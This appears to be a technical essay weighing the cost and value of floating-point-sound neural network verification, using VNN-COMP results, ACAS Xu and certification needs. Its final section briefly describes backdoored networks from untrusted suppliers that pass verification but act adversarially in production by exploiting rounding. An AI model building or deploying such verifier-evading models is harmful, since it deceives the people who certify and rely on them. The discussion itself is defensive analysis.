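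In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers discovered that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another because of rounding. They published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted a counterexample if its output came within 10⁻⁶ of a violation. The tolerance raised the number of wrong results from 62 to 495. Most of these came from SobolBox, whose developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". PyRAT's wrong results rose from zero to two. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place in the ranking.

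A tolerance can make a correct proof count as wrong. Suppose a verifier proves that an output always stays below 1, and another tool finds an input with output 0.9999995. Both are right, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ makes the second result count as a counterexample to the first. The 2026 rules avoid this by letting a counterexample overturn another tool's proof only if its input and output both satisfy the specification exactly. If the input does but the output misses by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still earns full points, but the other tool's proof stands.

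The organisers check outputs by running the network in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this run also involves rounding, so borderline cases may depend on how the network is executed. A verifier that is sound for real arithmetic could therefore lose 150 points for a correct proof if rounding in the floating-point reference run produced a violation.

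The counts of wrong results are weak evidence about rounding on their own. Agate, which finished last, had 955, and its developer reports a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT's team listed the same code version in both years, yet the tool's count rose from 5 (without tolerance) to 94, which suggests that the counts depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks and checks.

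### The case against paying

Murray explains that a false certificate for an ordinary network depends on the rounding errors in the margins at two images, the certified image and the one that refutes its certificate. Together, these errors must exceed both the slack by which the certified image passed and the certifier's overestimate of how far the exact margin could fall between the two images. In naturally trained float32 networks, the errors are usually far too small for this, as Murray's search at standard radii suggested. A user who wants more protection can run the network in float64, where Murray's unrestricted search found counterexamples only at radii of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ or less.

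The same computing time could instead go to a more precise analysis, which may certify more images. The SRI Lab compared DeepZ with the more precise DeepPoly, both of which use interval coefficients. On one CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.008, DeepPoly took seven times as long and raised the share of verified images from 33% to 40%. More precision doesn't always help: on an MNIST network at radius 0.1, DeepPoly took ten times as long and both verified 97%. Sound arithmetic that slowed a verifier by a similar factor could not certify any image that the same verifier would miss without it.

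Even a sound floating-point guarantee may not cover the deployed product. *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* describes execution on mixed accelerators as inherently nondeterministic, so a cloud service may not have one fixed order of operations to verify. GPUPoly's intervals do not reliably cover every possible order.

Vibecheck gives this side some practical support. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and make no claim about floating-point soundness. It came second in the 2026 competition with no recorded wrong results, but this is limited evidence because the competition relies on other entrants to expose false proofs. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, consists entirely of problems with counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find, so any proof there must be wrong. The organisers say they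 will explore using such known answers as the ground truth.

### What the time is worth in splits

The extra computing time that soundness requires is easiest to express for verifiers that repeatedly split a problem in two. The figures below are calculated, not measured.

If a verifier splits every subproblem in two at each level, it reaches a depth of about log₂(N) after computing N bounds. If sound arithmetic makes each bound take c times as much compute, the verifier can compute only N/c bounds with the same compute, and the depth falls by log₂(c).

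| Change in arithmetic | c | Levels lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two directed instructions instead of one | 2 | 1 |
| Three matrix products instead of one | 3 | 1.6 |
| GPUPoly's eight operations instead of one | 8 | 3 |
| Two float64 instructions instead of one in float32, on an A10 | 128 | 7 |

The table assumes that arithmetic limits the speed. The last row is so large because it includes the A10's much slower float64 arithmetic. A verifier that rechecks only its finished proofs would slow down much less.

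Losing three levels of splitting matters most when a network has few inputs. With five inputs, the verifier needs five levels to halve every input range once, so losing three leaves the ranges about 2^(3/5), or 1.5, times as wide on average. With 3,072 pixel values, three levels would halve only three of the ranges. Verifiers usually split such large problems by fixing ReLUs as on or off, so losing three levels leaves three fewer ReLUs fixed on each branch. That could change the result if a handful of ReLUs cause most of the looseness in the bounds, but probably not if hundreds remain unsettled.

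The levels also matter only for problems close to the time limit. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5%, with rates from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the classifier. If c were 8, the only additional timeouts would be on problems that had taken between 125 and 1,000 seconds. Ladner and colleagues do not report how many problems fell in that range.

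Better algorithms can make up for a level or two. The α,β-CROWN team reports that a method it added in 2025 more than halved the time needed to verify the stability of neural network controllers, which would offset a slowdown of c = 2 on those problems.

Extra splitting can recover some certificates lost to rounding, because the tighter bounds may exceed the allowance. But it can't help when the true smallest margin is below the allowance, since splitting the inputs does little to reduce the deployed network's rounding errors.

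### The case for paying

If a proof assumes that rounding is harmless and nobody has checked, the user has strong evidence of robustness but not a proof.

The argument from slack can't fill this gap by itself. To know that a margin of 0.01 is enough, a user needs an error bound showing that rounding can't change the margin by that much anywhere in the ball. Murray calls the small errors of naturally trained networks "a property of the model's arithmetic that the certifier never examines". Murray's altered networks had much larger rounding errors than the originals but passed with almost the same slack.

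The verifiers that win competitions may also leave little slack. A verifier that splits problems can stop work on a subproblem as soon as the subproblem's bound exceeds zero, so a proof with thousands of subproblems probably includes some that passed very narrowly. If a rounding error hides a violation in any one of them, the whole certificate is false. The looseness of the ReLU bounds gives some protection, but splitting is meant to remove that looseness. This account fits the false certificates obtained from MIPVerify by Jia and Rinard and by Zombori and colleagues, since MIPVerify also aims for a tight answer.

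These arguments require an error bound, but not necessarily interval coefficients. A single allowance on each margin, or a sound recheck of the finished proof, would also meet this requirement, often in much less computing time. The objection about computing time is therefore strongest against using sound arithmetic in every step of a long search.

### A benchmark comparison

Researchers who compare algorithms mainly want to know which one settles more problems, and for them the case against sound arithmetic is strong. Soundness is worth few points in the competition, where one wrong result loses as many points as 15 correct answers earn. If sound arithmetic had prevented α,β-CROWN's single wrong result in 2026, it would have raised the tool's score only if it lost fewer than 15 of the tool's 1,982 proofs, or less than 1%. (This ignores the organisers' rescaling of scores for each benchmark.)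 A tool gains points on average by answering "proved" on any problem where it has more than a 94% chance of being right.

Comparisons still need to state the arithmetic each tool uses. If one verifier runs in float32 with ordinary coefficients and another in float64 with intervals, a difference in speed may come more from the guarantee and the number format than from the algorithm. The incentives could also change, because the organisers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

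### A safety-critical device with fixed software

A manufacturer that controls the processor, compiler and network code can specify the number format and the order of operations in advance. The verifier can then model the operations the device performs, which largely answers the objection that a guarantee may not hold for the deployed system. A software update that changed those operations would require a new proof.

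The networks in such devices can also be small. The 45 ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories to prevent aircraft collisions, each have five inputs and 300 neurons. The competition's version contains 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each, or six hours in total. If sound arithmetic took eight times as long, the manufacturer could keep all three levels of splitting by extending the total to 48 hours. It would need to do this only once for each version of the software, so the fixed time limit that makes soundness a disadvantage in a competition hardly applies.

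Engineers can already verify these networks with commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is one step in a series of worked examples on verifying and deploying them. Since α,β-CROWN's developers don't claim floating-point soundness, a manufacturer that relied on this step would need a separate argument about rounding.

The need for regulators' approval gives manufacturers another reason to make that argument. Collins Aerospace, which contributed a benchmark to the competition, writes that safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance design and verification methods to be approved by certification authorities. It calls assessing correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions. Its description sets no limit on numerical error, but a manufacturer that submits a robustness proof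 as evidence should be able to say which arithmetic the proof covers and why it matches the device's arithmetic.

### A model from an untrusted supplier

The main argument against requiring floating-point soundness fails here because it depends on how ordinary networks behave, and a supplier can alter a network as Murray did. Limiting inputs to 8-bit images wouldn't help, because Murray's attacks on the altered networks used only such images.

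In slides, the manufacturer Continental (2026) presents the backdoors of Szász and colleagues as a threat of this sort, which it summarises as "Safe in verification" and "Adversarial in production".

Against such a supplier, the buyer needs both real-arithmetic soundness and a bound on the rounding error when the network runs, covering every order of addition the deployed system might use. Murray's certifier provides this bound for standard IEEE 754 arithmetic, and it rejected every input whose certificate the attacks had refuted.

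Floating-point soundness means losing some certificates for networks from honest suppliers. This loss was small in most of Murray's float32 tests but large for CIFAR-10. The method also needs a small Lipschitz constant, so the buyer may have to set conditions before the supplier trains the network.
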